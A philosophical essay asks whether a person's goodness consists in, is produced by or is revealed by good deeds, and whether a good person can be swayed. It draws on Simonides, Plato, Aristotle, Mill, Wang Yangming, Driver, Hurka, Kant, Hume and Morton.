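# Whether being good requires doing good, and whether a good person can be swayed from it

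## What is being asked when we ask whether someone is good?

People call both actions and persons morally good. Philosophers have variously held that a person's goodness lies in what they do, in the intentions behind it, or in a settled character that they act on when the occasion arises. Philosophers also disagree about how secure a person's goodness is, and whether temptation, argument, pressure or misfortune can lead a good person to do wrong.

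Both disputes already appear in a poem by Simonides of Ceos, a Greek lyric poet who lived from about 556 to 468 BC. He addressed it to Scopas, the son of a Thessalian king. *Perfect Virtue in Simonides' Ode to Scopas* (Irrera, 2022) dates the poem to probably around 513–510 BC. No independent copy survives, and scholars know the poem mainly from Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), in which Socrates argues about virtue with Protagoras, a sophist, or travelling teacher who took fees and professed to make people good.

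### Simonides' poem

Simonides begins by saying that it is hard for a man to become truly good, foursquare in hands, feet and mind, and without a flaw. He later criticizes Pittacus, traditionally one of the Seven Sages, for saying that it is hard to be good. Simonides writes that only a god can be good, and that a man cannot help being bad when irresistible misfortune overcomes him. Every man is good when he fares well and bad when he fares badly. Simonides will therefore not spend his life looking for a blameless person. He praises and loves everyone who willingly does nothing shameful, for "against necessity not even the gods make war". He is satisfied with a man who is not too lawless and who understands the justice that benefits a city.

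Protagoras thinks the poet Simonides contradicts himself by saying that it is hard to become good and then blaming Pittacus for saying the same thing.

Plato's Socrates defends Simonides by distinguishing becoming good from being good. He argues that a man can, with difficulty, become good for a time, but that no human being can stay good, which is what he takes Pittacus to mean by "being good". Misfortune can take away skill or goodness only from someone who has it. A storm can leave a skilled steersman helpless, and only a good doctor can become a bad one. Likewise, time, work, illness or some accident may make a good man bad, while a bad man has no goodness to lose.

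Beresford (2008) argued in *Nobody's Perfect* that this reading depends on putting the lines in the wrong order. For over two hundred years editors have placed the words about the god directly after Pittacus's saying. In that order, Simonides rejects the statement that being good is hard, which would naturally mean that he finds it fairly easy, and then adds that only a god can do it. To make sense of this, a reader has to suppose that he is correcting "hard" to "impossible". But a few lines later he says that any man is good when life treats him well. Taking "being good" to mean being good permanently doesn't solve the problem either, since a man who "cannot help being bad" when misfortune strikes is obviously bad at that moment, and nobody takes Simonides to mean that he is bad for ever.

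Beresford therefore moved the lines about the god and about misfortune into the opening stanza, right after the flawless man, and put the lines about the man who is good enough right after Pittacus's saying. This makes the argument much simpler. No human being is flawless, because everyone fails under some pressure, but Pittacus was still wrong to call goodness hard, because a basically decent person who does his best is a good man. The new order also yields three complete stanzas. The old one requires us to assume that seven lines near the beginning are lost, though many ancient authors quote the poem and none quotes those lines.

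Scholars still disagree, partly because Plato's evidence is hard to use. At one point Socrates says that the words about the god come in the very next phrase, and he explains them with Pittacus's own expression, "to be good". That favours the old order, so Beresford has to treat the expression as a slip. He points out that Socrates is arguing there that "hard" cannot mean "bad", since Simonides would then be assigning something bad to the god, and that this argument works only if Simonides himself, not Pittacus, has just called goodness hard. The reply is ingenious, but it sets aside the plainest remark about the order in Plato's text. Beresford claims only that the new text is more likely than the old one.

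Much also depends on how far to trust Socrates as a reader of poetry. He plainly jokes in parts of his speech, such as when he describes the Spartans as secret philosophers. Demos, in *Lyric Quotation in Plato*, nevertheless finds a serious purpose in the interpretation and warns that remarks that look absurd now, when we have only part of the poem, may have made sense to people who knew all of it. Irrera keeps the traditional order and defends the contrast between becoming and being. Greek readers did care about the difference between the two verbs. In Aristophanes' comedy *Frogs*, Aeschylus scolds Euripides for using "become" where he should have used "be". But Henry (1999), in *Simonides, PMG 542.1–3*, questioned whether "become" belongs in the opening line, though modern interpreters had all followed Protagoras in reading it there. Beresford, drawing on Henry, prefers "it is hard for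 there to be a truly good man", arguing that a thing built without a flaw does not *become* built without a flaw.

An older dispute concerns the word "good" itself. Many classicists since the early twentieth century have held that in at least part of the poem the Greek word *agathos* refers to aristocratic excellence, meaning rank, wealth and success. If they are right, the claim that misfortune makes a man bad is hardly a moral claim, since a ruined nobleman loses his standing whatever he does. Beresford (2009), in *Erasing Simonides*, rejected this approach. Its defenders infer from a change in what words meant that the Greeks were only then acquiring the idea of a morally good man. Beresford answers that words change meaning in this way all the time. "Generous" once meant "of high birth" and "nasty" once meant "dirty", but nobody concludes that earlier English speakers had no notion of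 generosity. Plato's characters, who lived much closer to Simonides' time than modern scholars do, also take the subject to be moral goodness throughout.

On a moral reading, Simonides says in either order of the lines that no human being is flawless and that he will praise people who do nothing shameful willingly. The order determines whether those people count as good. In the old order, they escape blame but cannot be good. In Beresford's order, they are good, and Simonides holds an early version of what philosophers might now call a threshold view, on which a person is good once they are good enough. Socrates rules this out by insisting that "truly" in the first line must go with "hard", because he thinks it would be silly to divide people into the truly good and the good but not truly so. Irrera replies that Simonides describes just such a division, with the flawless man at the top and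 the "healthy" man just above a minimum of decency. The Stoics later took the stricter view that only the sage, their perfectly wise and virtuous person, is good.

### Judging the act and judging the person

Simonides starts with the good man and ends by praising whoever does nothing shameful, moving without comment from what a man *is* to what he *does*. Act evaluation concerns whether a particular action was right or wrong, while agent evaluation concerns how good or bad the person who did it is. Spielthenner (2005), in *What Makes Actions Morally Good?*, describes two physicians who each tell a patient the truth about an incurable disease, one to plunge the patient into despair and the other to let him prepare himself and his family. Whatever makes telling the truth right or wrong applies equally to both, yet most people would think very differently of the two physicians.

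John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, sharply distinguished judging an action from judging the person who does it. Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness they produce, and critics complained that this ignores people's motives. Mill answered that the critics had confused the rule of action with the motive for following it. He thought that a person's motive makes no difference to whether the act is right, but that it does bear on "the worth of the agent". In his view, someone who pulls a drowning man out of the water does the right thing, whatever their motive.

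A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected with a harder case. Suppose a tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape, and the tyrant saves him from drowning in order to torture him. Surely, Davies argued, that rescue is not morally right. In a footnote to *Utilitarianism*, Mill agreed about the tyrant but denied that the case refuted his view. He argued that the tyrant and an ordinary rescuer differ in their acts as well as their motives, because the tyrant's rescue is only the first step of an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. Mill thought Davies had confused motive with intention. For Mill, the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention, which is what the agent wills to do, while the motive is the feeling that makes the agent will it.

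A more ordinary rescue shows what each of these terms covers. A woman walking by a river sees a stranger go under, wades in and drags him to the bank.

Her *intention* is what she is trying to do, which is to get the man out of the water alive. Her *motive* is the concern or desire that moves her. She might be alarmed for him, hope for a reward, or wish to look brave in front of her friends, and any of these could go with the same intention. A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act, feel or choose in a certain way. She has a disposition to help if she would have stopped for a lost child last week and will stop for a fallen cyclist next month. The rescue alone does not show whether she has that disposition. Spielthenner notes that an extravagant person sometimes wants to save money. Similarly, a person who cares little about others may feel one sharp pang of concern by a river.

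A *virtue* is a good trait of character, and most philosophers understand it as a disposition to act, feel and judge well. Judging well matters as much as acting and feeling well. If the woman cannot swim and the current is strong, wading in may only drown two people, so someone with good judgement runs for a rope. Aristotle defined virtue of character as a settled state "concerned with choice", lying in a mean that reason determines. *Moral Character*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes this to mean that virtue is not a feeling, a capacity or a mere tendency to behave in particular ways. It has a behavioural side, doing certain kinds of thing, and a psychological side, having the right motives, aims, concerns and perspective.

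Mill's division between motive and intention is useful but less clear-cut than he suggests. If the woman rescues the man to collect a reward, she also wills to collect the reward. Mill could say that this is part of her intention and changes nothing, because collecting a reward harms nobody. But then we have to decide how much of a plan counts as part of the act before we can tell motive from intention. The tyrant's case seems easy only because the torture that follows is so terrible.

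Evaluating an agent involves more than evaluating motives. Spielthenner observes that most thieves bear their victims no ill will. They want money, which is a morally neutral desire, and the theft is bad because they lack a concern they ought to have. Similarly, a man at the river who hears the shouting and walks on because he is late for lunch has an innocent motive. His fault is that the shouting did not move him. Spielthenner also considers carelessness. A dog owner who gives no thought to how the animal will react to children playing deserves blame even if it attacks nobody, and no bad motive or intention explains why. Mill leaves some room for this, since he says that a motive matters most to our estimate of a person when it indicates "a good or a bad habitual disposition". Judging the agent therefore requires considering what kind of person acted, including what that person failed to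 notice or care about.

### Three claims about deeds

If judging a person involves more than judging their acts, we can ask what deeds have to do with being good. People who say that a good person must do good things may mean any of three things.

People who say that being good requires doing good may mean that being a good person consists in doing good things. Several people whom Socrates questions in Plato's dialogues start from a similar idea. Laches suggests that courage is standing one's ground in battle, and Cephalus that justice is giving back what one has borrowed. Socrates answers with counterexamples. Standing one's ground may be foolish and put others at needless risk, and a just person would see that it is dangerous to return a borrowed sword to an owner who has gone mad. These examples show that no short list of outward behaviours can define goodness. A defender can drop the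 simple rules and say that goodness consists in doing what is right in each situation, but must still say whether two rescuers who both do right, one from concern and the other for show, are equally good.

Or they may mean that good deeds *produce* goodness, as practice produces a musician. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just actions. Socrates quotes similar lines from Hesiod, in which the gods have made the road to virtue hard, though virtue is easy to possess at the top. On this view, someone may do good things for years without yet being good. A person who has become good remains good even on a day when there is nothing to do.

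The remaining possibility is that good deeds are *evidence* of goodness. Spielthenner says we call a person greedy only because we have seen that person act in a certain way in various situations. We can infer character from deeds because, as Mill puts it, a good disposition is a bent of character from which useful actions are likely to arise. But this evidence can mislead, since a rescue done for applause looks the same from the bank as one done out of concern. It can also be missing, since nobody may ever fall into the river while the woman is walking past. Deeds are also not the only evidence. Aristotle took what a person enjoys and finds painful to be a sign of character too, so the evidence is mixed when someone does the generous thing but resents every minute of it.

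The three claims are compatible, and Aristotle can accept both that deeds form character and that they reveal it. But the claims have different implications for a person who does nothing. If deeds constitute goodness, someone who never acts well is not good, whatever the reason. If deeds produce goodness, such a person has probably not become good, though a different upbringing might have made them so. If deeds are only evidence of goodness, the person may be as good as anyone, but other people could not know it.

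### Three meanings of "cannot be swayed"

The claim that a good person cannot be swayed is also ambiguous, as rival readings of Simonides show. He says that a man cannot help being bad when misfortune throws him down. Socrates takes this to mean a change in what the man is, like a doctor's loss of his skill. Beresford takes it to mean a lapse, in which war, poverty, the death of a child or an overpowering passion drives someone to do something he later remembers with shame, though he may still be a good man. Another fragment, which many scholars attribute to Simonides, lists some of these forces: the desire for gain, the sting of Aphrodite, and reckless feuding.

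So "a good person cannot be swayed" may mean that a good person never acts wrongly, or that a good person never loses the trait that made them good. Neither claim follows from the other. Suppose that the woman at the river, who has helped strangers all her life, walks past a drowning man one night because she is numb with grief. She has acted wrongly, but whether she has lost her disposition to help depends on what she would do on other nights, and one failure does not show that she would fail again. Suppose instead that she slowly stops caring about other people over twenty years, during which nobody near her needs help. She has lost the trait, although she has done no wrong that anyone could identify.

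The strongest meaning is that a good person is *unable* to act wrongly or to stop being good. Simonides held that a god has this security and men do not. Socrates, who held that nobody does wrong willingly, looked for it in knowledge. A spotless life does not prove that someone had it, because they may never have met the misfortune that would have led them to do wrong. Two people can have identical records even though one would have taken the first serious bribe and the other would have refused any sum. They differ in robustness, the degree to which someone would still act well if circumstances were different. People who call a friend incorruptible usually mean that the friend's robustness is very high, which is a much weaker claim than that the friend could not possibly do wrong.

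A single wrong act by a good person would refute the claims that good people never act wrongly and that they are unable to, but not the claim that they never lose their goodness. A defender of the stronger claims can always reply that anyone who gives way was never truly good. That protects the claims from any counterexample, but only by making invulnerability part of the meaning of "good", and it leaves open whether any human being is good in that sense. If Beresford has the lines in the right order, Simonides used the word more generously, expecting good people to fail when necessity was too strong for them and praising them anyway.

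## Must a good person do good things?

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people become good only by doing good things. They acquire virtue as they acquire a craft, by practising it, whereas they have sight before they use it. Nature makes people able to acquire virtue, but they have to develop it through habit. If people had their characters by nature, training could not change them, just as throwing a stone into the air ten thousand times would not train it to rise.

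Practice can also make people worse. Bad lyre-players became bad by playing the lyre, and someone who keeps running from danger becomes a coward. But the comparison with crafts is limited. Curzer (2023) points out that apprentice carpenters start with no habits of cabinet-making, whereas people who set out to become virtuous already have good and bad habits, which they picked up without planning to. They have to replace old habits as well as form new ones. This probably makes practice more important, since a liar who only thinks about honesty still has the habit of lying.

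Aristotle holds that people become just by doing just acts, and he considers the objection that anyone who does just acts must already be just, as anyone who writes grammatically must already know grammar. He answers that a person can write a grammatical sentence by luck or at someone else's suggestion, and is a grammarian only if they write it from their own knowledge of grammar.

The state of the person matters even more in virtue than in a craft. A table can be well made whatever its maker was thinking, but to do a just act *justly*, a person must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a firm and unchangeable character". Suppose a boy finds a purse and returns it to its owner because his father makes him. He has done what a just person would do, but not in the way a just person would do it. So he can do just acts before he is just, and learning to be just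 by doing them is not circular.

Aristotle's definitions may still be circular. He calls an act just when it is the sort of thing a just person would do. If he explained a just person only as someone who does just acts in the right way, each definition would depend on the other. Hurka (2006) points out in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions* that anyone who explains good acts by good character has to identify good traits without relying on good acts. Aristotle has the beginnings of an answer. He says that virtue is the state that makes human beings do their characteristic work well, and he takes that work to be a life guided by reason. Readers who doubt that human beings have a characteristic work will need another way to avoid the circle.

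It is also unclear how repeating an act could give someone a new reason for doing it. The boy might return purses for years and only get better at earning his father's praise. *Uneasy Virtue* (Driver, 2001) rejects much of Aristotle's theory but defends him against the charge that he reduces virtue to mechanical habit. On her reading, people acquire virtue through habit, but the virtue itself requires thought, unlike a habit of smoking. Practice shows learners what right action is like, as playing chess teaches people to recognize good moves, and it helps them adopt good aims as their own. They still need practical wisdom, the ability to work out what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle adds that a good upbringing teaches children to enjoy and dislike the right things. So the boy may notice the owner's relief and begin to care about it. But he may not, so on Aristotle's account, doing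 just acts is necessary but not sufficient for becoming just.

Aristotle complains that most people, instead of practicing good actions, "take refuge in theory" and think that philosophy will make them good. The Greek word is *logos*, which Sententiae Antiquae's *Being Good* translates as "talk" instead of "theory". He compares these people to patients who listen carefully to their doctors but do nothing they are told. Understanding even excellent advice does not cure them. This argument is about how to become good, and it does not settle what someone who is already good has to do.

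### Virtue asleep

Aristotle thinks that a person can have virtue while asleep, or even through a lifetime of inactivity, but that nobody would call such a life happy unless they were defending a theory at all costs. By happiness he means living well as a whole, and he thinks it matters a great deal whether the best thing in life is having virtue or using it. He compares life to the Olympic Games, where the crowns go to those who compete rather than to the strongest and most beautiful people present. In the same way, those who act win the good things in life. Near the end of the Nicomachean Ethics, he again argues that happiness is not a disposition, because if it were, someone who slept all his life and lived like a plant could have it.

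Aristotle concludes from this only that the sleeper is not happy. The sleeper can still be good, just as a strong man who watches the Games from the stands is still strong, though he wins nothing. Aristotle also remarks that goodness and badness show least in sleep, which makes sense only if good and bad people still differ while they are sleeping. The sleeper lacks the exercise of virtue, which Aristotle values more than merely possessing it.

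He does connect virtue itself with deeds in another way, saying that we praise just and brave people, and virtue too, because of the actions that come from them. A trait with no tendency to lead to good action would not deserve this praise, but a trait can have that tendency even when it isn't being exercised.

### Knowing what is good and not doing it

Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Chinese general, official and philosopher, connected being good and doing good more closely. The orthodox Confucianism of his time followed Zhu Xi (1130–1200), whose commentaries were the basis of the civil service examinations. Wang complained that Zhu's followers tried to perfect their moral knowledge before acting on it, and that they reached the end of their lives without acting because their knowledge never seemed perfect enough. He taught instead that knowledge and action are one.

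Wang Yangming's student Xu Ai objected that everyone knows they should be devoted to their parents and respectful to their elder brothers, yet many people are neither. Wang answered that selfish desires had come between their knowledge and their action. "If one knows but does not act, one simply does not yet know", he said, in Lederman's translation (*What Is the "Unity" in the "Unity of Knowledge and Action"?*, 2022). Someone who smells a foul odour hates it at once, without deciding to. A man with a blocked nose may see the foul thing and not much mind it, but only because he does not know the smell. Wang also thought that people know pain, cold and hunger only by having felt them. Likewise, he thought, being able to say the right words about devotion to parents is not enough to know it.

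These comparisons are not enough to establish Wang's claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming* describes a student who is caught plagiarizing an essay and admits that he knew it was wrong but wanted an easy A. Wang has to deny that the student knew it was wrong. But a person who has been hungry before can know what hunger is without wanting to eat now, and the student might similarly know that cheating is wrong without caring now. Perhaps seeing that something is bad always involves some aversion to it, but people don't always act on their motives. They often find someone attractive, for example, and do nothing about it.

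Lederman argues that Wang's claim concerns only "genuine knowledge", and that Wang can allow that Xu Ai's neglectful sons know their duty in some ordinary sense. Wang inherited the term from earlier philosophers who had given it some content, so he isn't just making his claim true by adding the word "genuine". Cheng Yi observed that everyone knows tigers are dangerous, but only a man who has been mauled by one changes colour at the news that a tiger is nearby. This is a real difference in how people know something, and we can recognize it without looking at what they go on to do. The problem for Wang is that it is a difference in how people react, not in how they act, since the plagiarist might turn pale at the thought of cheating and still cheat.

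Lederman thinks Wang held that people have genuine knowledge of filial devotion only while they are acting devotedly. This is stronger than another suggestion he considers, that people with this knowledge will act on it whenever the occasion arises. Wang stresses that people acquire the knowledge by acting, and it is easy to move from that to the claim that they keep it only by acting. If Lederman is right, a devoted daughter seems to lose her knowledge whenever she stops to do something else, which is much harsher than anything in Aristotle.

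Wang's claim is less harsh if "action" covers a great deal. In a letter translated in *The Philosophy*, Wang says that the desire for food leads at once to a purpose that is already "the beginning of the act" of eating. Lederman also believes that Wang counted some feelings as actions, though he doubts that Wang had this in mind when he answered Xu Ai. If the daughter's concern for her parents is itself a kind of action, it is quite plausible that nobody genuinely knows devotion without it. But then Wang has tied knowledge to caring, and someone may care a great deal and still fail to help.

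Wang's practical argument is better. He thought teachers should stress knowledge to people who act on impulse and action to people who speculate and never begin, and he described his doctrine as medicine for the bookish. A correspondent, Gu Lin, asked whether the doctrine was merely useful to tell students. Wang replied that it was both an urgent remedy and a true description of knowledge and action. As a remedy, it is close to Aristotle's complaint about the disobedient patients, but Aristotle's patients may have understood their doctor, whereas Wang would say they had not.

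### Traits that do good

Aristotle and Wang both care about a good person's inner state, whereas Driver holds that a virtue is simply a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. She reached this view partly by considering people who seem virtuous even though they are mistaken about something. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn protects the runaway slave Jim while believing it is wrong to do so, and modest people may underrate their own achievements. If such people have virtues, then having a virtue does not require the knowledge that, on Driver's reading, Aristotle thought it did.

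Hartman and Bronson give the details in *Consequentialism and Virtue*. The good in question is the flourishing of people in a society. A virtue must regularly do more good than harm, but it doesn't have to produce as much good as possible. Whether a trait is a virtue depends on its actual effects across everyone who has it, and can change with the circumstances. Driver thinks chastity used to be a virtue because unchaste women faced disaster, and stopped being one when birth control and paternity tests removed much of the danger.

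Driver's view ties goodness to deeds only indirectly. It judges kindness by its effects in everyone who has it, so a man whose own kindness always happens to backfire still has a virtue. A virtue can also lead someone to do the wrong thing. If a sheriff would do the most good by handing an innocent man over to a violent mob, consequentialists who judge each act by its results must say that he ought to do it. But a readiness to give up innocent people generally does harm, so a sheriff with good traits would probably refuse, and on Driver's view his goodness would then lead him to act wrongly.

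Well-meaning traits that do harm seem to show that whether a trait is a virtue depends partly on its effects. Fileva's *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* describes someone who gives money to an addicted sister out of compassion and so keeps the addiction going. It also describes a parent who has no wish to hit her children but beats them because she believes responsible parents should. It would be odd to call either tendency a virtue, however kind or dutiful the motive. Fileva says we teach children to be helpful because help benefits the people who receive it, not because helpfulness comes from a fine motive.

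Driver's account gives the right answer about the beatings, but its answer about the sister depends on how we describe the trait. The same person can be described as compassionate, which is a virtue because compassion usually does good, or as tending to give addicts money, which is not a virtue because it does harm. These cases also don't show that people with harmful traits are bad. Fileva thinks the parent may deserve no blame at all, even though her readiness to beat her children is not a virtue.

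Driver herself invented the hardest case of a trait that does good despite bad motives, and Hartman (2015) examines it at length in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck*. In this case, the children of creatures called Mutors live twice as long if someone beats them when they are exactly 5.57 years old. A few Mutors intensely desire to beat children of exactly that age. They do it purely for pleasure, and parents bring their children to them. Since the beatings do far more good than harm, the desire to give them is part of a virtue by Driver's definition.

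Driver admits that the Mutors' trait does not seem like a virtue, and tries to explain why. Among humans, good intentions nearly always go with virtues, and people who enjoy hurting children do terrible harm. We may therefore be judging the Mutors by reactions that suit only humans. She also points out that parents who want a child vaccinated look for a doctor who does it well, and do not care whether the doctor works for money or prestige.

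Hartman replies that the parents' choice shows only that the doctor's trait is useful. A person whose pleasant smell calmed quarrels would be useful too, but Driver does not count a pleasant smell as a moral virtue. Hartman then compares a Mutor who beats children for fun with a benevolent Mutor whose kindness does exactly as much good. On Driver's view neither is better, and hardly anyone would agree. Driver could say that our experience of humans misleads us here as well. Hartman grants that such explanations are hard to refute, but they are equally hard to confirm, and a theory of virtue is less plausible if it has to explain away so firm a judgement.

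He suggests that Driver should also count what a trait would do in circumstances slightly different from the actual ones. This would stop a trait from becoming a virtue through sheer luck. It helps with the Mutors if a small change in their biology would make the beatings harmful. But we could also imagine creatures whose children would need the beatings in any similar circumstances, and those who enjoyed giving the beatings would be no more admirable.

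Selfishness is a more familiar example. Driver thinks it wildly implausible that selfishness does more good than harm overall. Fileva answers that in a society that reliably rewards good behaviour, a thoroughly selfish person could do good all their life and still not be virtuous. She imagines a scientist who cures cancer to outdo a colleague he envies. We would gladly give him a prize, and if he would never harm anyone to get it, he is also minimally decent. But to be virtuous, he would have to be moved by something that makes the cure worth finding, such as the patients' suffering. On her view, good effects and other objective reasons determine which kinds of behaviour we should encourage, but a person has the virtue only if their motives align with those reasons. This explains both the harmful parent and the helpful Mutor, while Driver's account explains only the parent.

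Ordinary opinion supports Driver only in part. Hartman and Bronson report experiments by Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely (2013) in which people without philosophical training gave good effects more weight than good motives when judging whether a trait was a virtue. Fileva cites the same work as a sign that non-philosophers like the view that a virtue requires both. These descriptions are compatible, and neither describes people as thinking that only effects matter.

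### A good act out of character

Driver and Aristotle disagree about what makes a trait good, but both look for virtue in lasting traits. Hurka thinks an account of virtue should start instead with particular acts, desires and feelings, which we call "generous" or "brave" just as we do people. For Aristotle, an act is fully virtuous only if it comes from a firm character. Hurka, following the twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross, holds that an act is virtuous if the person does it from a good motive, such as a desire to relieve someone's pain. He then explains a virtuous trait as a disposition to have such motives and act on them.

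The two views differ on good acts that are out of character. Hurka imagines a companion who stops to give $20 to a homeless person, apparently out of concern for her. We say "That was generous of you" without asking whether the companion often does this. If we learn that the companion only wanted to impress us, we take the compliment back. If we learn that she has never done it before, we may call the act uncharacteristically generous, which would be a contradiction if generous acts had to come from a generous character. Similarly, no military committee would refuse a medal to a soldier who threw himself on a grenade to save his comrades just because he might have been acting out of character.

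An Aristotelian could reply that we treat such acts as sufficient evidence of a trait. But then we should withdraw our praise when we learn the trait is missing, and we don't. Another reply, drawing on the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, is that impulses without a settled trait behind them tend to be shallow. Someone who has never given before may be responding to a particular look on a beggar's face, and a slightly stronger contrary impulse would have stopped him. Hurka answers that a timid soldier can, just once, care about his comrades enough to die for them. Besides, if we value the depth of his concern, we value something about his state of mind when he acted, and a lasting trait matters only as a sign of it.

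Hurka compares two acts done from the same motive, felt equally strongly, where only one comes from a stable trait. He sees no reason to think the act that comes from the trait is better in itself. The twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore valued dispositions even less. The philosopher Arden Ali notes that Moore thought the mind of a person acting from a good motive contained something good in itself, but called Aristotle's admiration for the virtues a "gross absurdity".

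Hurka seems to me right about single acts, but let the comparison with Aristotle be fair.

Aristotle says that praise belongs to virtue, because virtue leads people to do noble deeds, while encomia, or speeches in someone's honour, celebrate the deeds themselves. So Aristotle could honour the soldier for what he did, but he could not call the act brave in the full sense, though most people would call it that without hesitation.

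Even so, a brave act does not make the soldier a brave man. Hurka accepts that bravery as a trait is a standing disposition, and that such dispositions are very useful and may have some value in themselves. He adds that his view of virtuous acts would hold even if psychologists showed that few people have stable traits. But anyone who asks whether the soldier is a good person is asking about more than his motives on one occasion.

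### Do deeds constitute, produce or reveal goodness?

None of these arguments shows that being a good person is just a matter of doing good things. Driver comes closest, because she holds that a trait's goodness depends entirely on its effects, and people's traits have most of their effects through what they do. The Mutors are a strong reason to reject her account. Wang makes action part of genuinely knowing what is good, but his claim is most convincing when "action" includes caring. Aristotle thinks that good activity constitutes a good *life*, which a good person may fail to have. Hurka shows that a single act can be good in its own right, not merely as a sign of character, but the act is virtuous because of its motive.

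The case that doing good makes a person good is much stronger. Aristotle argues for it directly, and Wang agrees that people come to know devotion to their parents only by practising it. But neither shows that practice always makes a person good.

All four philosophers can accept that deeds are evidence of goodness. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, whom Fileva quotes, went further, saying that virtuous actions get their merit only from their motives and count merely as signs of them. If deeds are signs of character, a person who has had many chances to help others and never taken one is very unlikely to be good. Such a person has missed the practice that makes people good and repeatedly failed to do what a good person would usually have done.

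## Is someone good who fails, or never gets the chance to act?

Someone who tries to help and achieves nothing, or who never has a chance to try, is harder to judge than someone who has had many chances to help and taken none. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Immanuel Kant (1785) held that failure takes nothing away from the worth of a good will. By a good will he meant, roughly, a will that acts from respect for what morality requires and makes every effort in its power.

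Kant begins by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage, self-control, wealth and even happiness are good in many ways, but each can make a bad person worse. Staying calm, for example, makes a villain more dangerous and also more abominable to us. A good will is good because of its willing, whatever comes of it. If someone makes their greatest effort but accomplishes nothing because of bad luck or poor natural gifts, Kant writes, their good will would still "shine like a jewel". He compares usefulness to the jewel's setting, which makes it easier to handle and attracts people who can't judge jewels, but doesn't determine its worth.

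Kant adds in brackets that the will he is praising is "not a mere wish" but summons every means in its control. Intention, on this view, already includes effort. Suppose that the woman at the river wades in, but the current carries the drowning man away before she reaches him. Her will keeps its full worth if she did everything she could. Kant's praise would not apply to her if she had only stood on the bank and hoped with all her heart that he would survive. It also doesn't apply to a man who says year after year that he means to visit a sick friend who lives around the corner.

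Fink, in *Acting with Good Intentions*, connects the two in a similar way, since he treats intending to do something as trying to do it. He also agrees with Kant about results. If you give money to a charity to help the poor, and the charity mishandles the money or never receives it, you have still done something generous. Here he disagrees with Christine Swanton, who holds that a generous act has to hit the target of generosity, which might be relieving need. Fink is surely right about a single gift. A donor who hears that the charity loses most of what it receives, and keeps giving without reconsidering, is harder to defend.

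Wood, in *The Good Will*, thinks that for Kant, people have a good will if they adopt good principles and work out what those principles require. Carrying the principles out takes strength of character, which Kant calls virtue, and a person can have a good will without it. Wood cites a later work in which Kant says that a childish sort of weakness can coexist with "the best will". Wood thinks this matches ordinary speech, since we say of a friend who procrastinates and lets people down that he has the best will in the world.

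This is hard to reconcile with the condition about means. Someone who could get up and help, but gives in to laziness, has not summoned every means in their control. Wood could answer that a person may sincerely choose the means to a good end and then falter. But he admits that if someone continually gives in to temptation, we have reason to doubt whether they ever adopted the principles they profess. He also points out that, on his reading, the bad conduct that follows doesn't make a weak person's good will any less good. That is much harder to believe than Kant's claim about bad luck, because the weak person could have done better.

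Wood also warns against concluding too quickly that someone who shows a good will is a good person. A basically bad person can show a good will now and then, a good person can show a bad one, and most people have a mixture of both. So Kant gives us a reason not to think less of people for failing when they did their best, but he doesn't tell us which people are good.

### Virtue in rags

Kant's unlucky person can at least try to do good, but a prisoner in solitary confinement may have nobody to help and no way to try. Hume observed in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that we admire good people even in this condition. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", he wrote, and people still love a man for it when he is in a dungeon or a desert and can no longer act on it.

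This was awkward for Hume, because he thought we approve of traits like kindness out of sympathy with the people who benefit from them, and nobody benefits from the prisoner's kindness. Hume raised the objection himself, that a means which never achieves its end is incomplete and cannot get any merit from that end. He answered that imagining the benefits is enough for us to approve. We admire a well-planned house even if we know nobody will ever live in it, and a strong physique in a man who will never leave prison. In the same way, when someone's character is fitted to do good, we imagine the good it would do and overlook whatever is missing. If the person is also lucky enough to help people, we feel more pleasure, but Hume says we do not call that person more virtuous.

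Hume explains why we admire the prisoner but doesn't show that we should. If the imagination overlooks the facts, perhaps we ought to correct it. The comparison with the house suggests a better defence. The prisoner is kind whether or not he can act kindly, just as the house has good stairs and sound walls whether or not anyone moves in. Aristotle and Driver could both agree, since neither thinks people lose a virtue when they cannot use it.

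The comparison fails when we ask how anyone could know that a man is good. We can inspect an empty house by walking through it, but we cannot inspect a character that way. Hume himself says that actions are better indications of character than words, or even wishes and feelings. The dungeon therefore removes the best evidence of a man's goodness along with his opportunity to act on it. When we admire a good man in rags, we usually know how he behaved before he lost his money. But even a prisoner can show something of his character by being patient with a guard or forgiving the person who betrayed him.

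### The well-meaning bungler

Kant and Hume both imagine a good person thwarted by circumstances, but sometimes the trouble seems to lie in the person. In *Moral Incompetence*, Morton (2006) describes a professor, Ruth, who has just chaired the oral exam of a graduate student, Sam. The committee passes him, but its members agree that he is not suited to research and should consider leaving. Ruth tells Sam that he has passed, and then that most of them think he doesn't have what it takes. When she sees his distress, she assures him that the department will write him strong letters for law school. Then she remembers that she has a class to teach and offers him an appointment the following week. Sam becomes dangerously depressed and thinks about suicide, until another professor gets him to the university health service.

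Anyone might misjudge one conversation, but Morton supposes that this keeps happening to Ruth. She means to be kind, but it never comes across. She doesn't notice, because she is too confident of her intentions to pay much attention to the results. She could have asked colleagues who knew Sam better how he was likely to take the news, or started with a long talk about his plans, but she didn't think of either. Morton says she may be more of a menace than someone who is slightly unkind.

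Cases like Ruth's support an objection to Kant that Wood draws from G. W. F. Hegel, a German philosopher of the next generation. Hegel wrote that a person is the series of his actions. On this view, good intentions have no special status. They are good as part of a whole that also includes good actions and results, just as Kant thinks courage is good only when it accompanies a good will. If people with fine principles regularly bungle their actions, their principles may even be part of what is wrong with them. Wood adds that praise for good intentions can help disguise oppression, since the people who run a cruel institution may mean well.

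Wood also suggests a reply on Kant's behalf. Anyone who condemns the whole combination of intentions, actions and results must rely on some principle, and must be ready to stand by it whatever it is combined with. So the critics give their own willing the unlimited value that they deny to everyone else's. Wood is not sure that this settles the matter, and it probably doesn't. I can judge other people by a principle without thinking that everyone who adopts it deserves admiration, however badly they apply it.

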